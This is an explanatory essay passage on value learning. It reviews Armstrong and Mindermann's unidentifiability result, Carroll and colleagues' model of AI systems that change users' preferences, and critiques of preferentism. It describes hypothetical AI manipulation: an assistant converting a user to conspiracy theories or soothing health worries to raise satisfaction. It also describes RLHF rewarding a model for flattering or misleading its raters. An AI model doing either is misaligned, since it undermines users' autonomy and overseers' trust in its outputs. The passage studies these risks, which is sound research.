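When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, the same measure of complexity that Legg and Hutter use. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so the original and reversed pairs are about equally simple.

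Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the dieter wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she always wants to do exactly what she is about to do. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify how strongly doughnuts tempt her and which of her choices were mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer, though they give only an informal argument for this. Their results also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

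Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice people guess one another's goals fairly well, and that inverse reinforcement learning works on many well-defined tasks. They conclude that successful guesses rely on assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and behaviour alone isn't enough to derive them.

### What would break the tie

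The simplest such assumption is that people choose what they value more often than chance. This rules out the anti-rational diner but doesn't determine how much of the real diner's behaviour is due to weakness. A machine could also trust people's judgements of one another's mistakes, since these often agree. A third option is to assume resource rationality, which treats mistakes as sensible shortcuts that save effort. A person who thinks hard to find the best café and then avoids it doesn't seem to fit this description, because she saves no effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption might solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted a related proposal, which treats biases as optimal for the environments of human ancestors, because it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

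Knowing how a person reaches her decisions would also help researchers infer her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and bets against an opponent who is behaving very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same bet. If researchers could see that her reasoning used only the cards, the first explanation would be much more likely. But to see this in her brain, they would have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents the opponent.

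An observer could instead ask the person what her goal is, but her answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence of her goal only if she is honest and usually right about herself. Experiments on choice blindness give some reason to be cautious about assuming that people are usually right about themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. That would work for the dieter but not for Emily, who quit her doctorate on impulse but had good reasons to leave. An assistant that trusted her considered judgement would have talked her into staying. Each of these assumptions is reasonable for most people most of the time, so a machine would do better to combine several and remain uncertain than to rely on only one.

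### When the machine can change what a person wants

The work discussed so far assumes that a person has one goal to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that aims to maximise her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about health than by encouraging her to eat salad. She would really be satisfied in the end, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

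Their model extends a standard one in which an agent's action changes the state of the world and brings a reward. They add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change both the world and $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. To say what the machine should maximise, someone has to decide which $\theta$ does the judging:

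$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first sum scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, the second by her initial preferences, and the third by her final ones. In each sum, $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the machine's action.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Over three showings, the first standard, which scores each showing by the preferences he has at the time, gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it favors converting him. The total is −300 by his initial preferences and +300 by his final ones.

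Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found a serious cost in each.

| Whose preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | The machine can ignore every earlier objection |
| Those she has at the start | She can't legitimately change her mind, and may end up miserable |
| Those she would have had without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
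| Those she has at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | The machine is less capable and misses delayed harm |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have, so that none is worse off than without the machine | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

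Serving a person's initial preferences may still serve the person badly, though it seems safe because the machine gains nothing by changing those preferences for their own sake. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant pushes him into that life, he comes to hate it, but the assistant should still keep him there according to his initial preferences.

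Idealised preferences, such as those a person would have if she knew more, belong in the row for one correct set. They work well when she is simply misinformed. For example, if she would stop eating at a café once she knew about its kitchen, the assistant can book somewhere else. Idealised preferences work less well for a transformative experience such as parenthood, because neither the earlier nor the later self is necessarily better informed about what matters.

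Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. In Bob's case, influencing him benefits the system only from the third showing, so a short-sighted system would leave him alone. But a short-sighted system would also choose clickbait, which gets attention at first but later loses the reader's trust. Carroll and colleagues proved that in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, a system that serves momentary preferences will bring about the change if it looks far enough ahead and the changed person is easier to satisfy on average.

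They argue that existing systems implicitly adopt some of these standards. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time serves momentary preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Because people judge the answers after reading them, this resembles serving final preferences, and it can reward the model for flattering or misleading the people judging.

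The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the machine has full information about the person's preferences and how they will change, so better inference would not remove the difficulty. The model can't determine which changes are acceptable, because its numbers could stay the same if a good education replaced the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

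### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with treating preferences as basic, an approach they call preferentism. According to preferentism, people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents should do so, and a machine serves one person by satisfying her preferences, or many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference shows only that a person ranks one option above another, not why. A machine that has recorded only that Nora chose a public concert over a private rehearsal can't predict what she would think of a recording. If it also had information about whether she cared about being heard, being paid or being admired, it could make a reasonable prediction. They propose modelling a choice in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several values, weighs these values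 against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

Sometimes a person can't weigh her goals against each other. For example, she may have to choose between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. Her preferences may be incomplete, and a utility function would rank the two options even though she doesn't.

They therefore suggest that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help her understand a hard choice without making it for her, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. It would still learn her preferences, but as information it needs for the job. It might remind the dieter of the request she made that morning and then let her decide.

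Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already do something like this. People who rate a language model's answers usually say which is more helpful or follows the instructions better, rather than which would improve their own lives. They also accept that a single reward function is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

A defender of preferences could reply that this gives the machine, or whoever writes its standards, too much room to overrule people for their own good. The result by Armstrong and Mindermann also applies to the proposal. An assistant that respects Nora's values has to infer them from the same words and actions, and behaviour fits more than one set of values just as it fits more than one set of preferences. The proposal helps mainly with deciding what to do while her values are uncertain.

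*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, also rejects preferentism but disputes the remedy. It holds that even coherent and legitimate preferences often make societies work badly, and that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes a minimum standard that systems must never violate, with freedom to differ above it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) also favours prohibitions, arguing that what makes one answer better than another depends on too many interacting details for any finite set of rules or examples to capture. Prohibitions could stop an assistant from deceiving the dieter but wouldn't determine what it should suggest for lunch.

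*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, and that a user's satisfaction alone can't show whether a system has respected her or shaped what she wants. Her satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the system has served her well.

Another proposal is to build personal AI advisers around the kind of person each user hopes to become. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that whoever controls such an adviser could use it to manipulate people. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that his design would prevent third parties from interfering if developers followed it. Users would still depend on developers to do so, and an adviser that knew Nora secretly wanted admiration would be well placed to exploit her.
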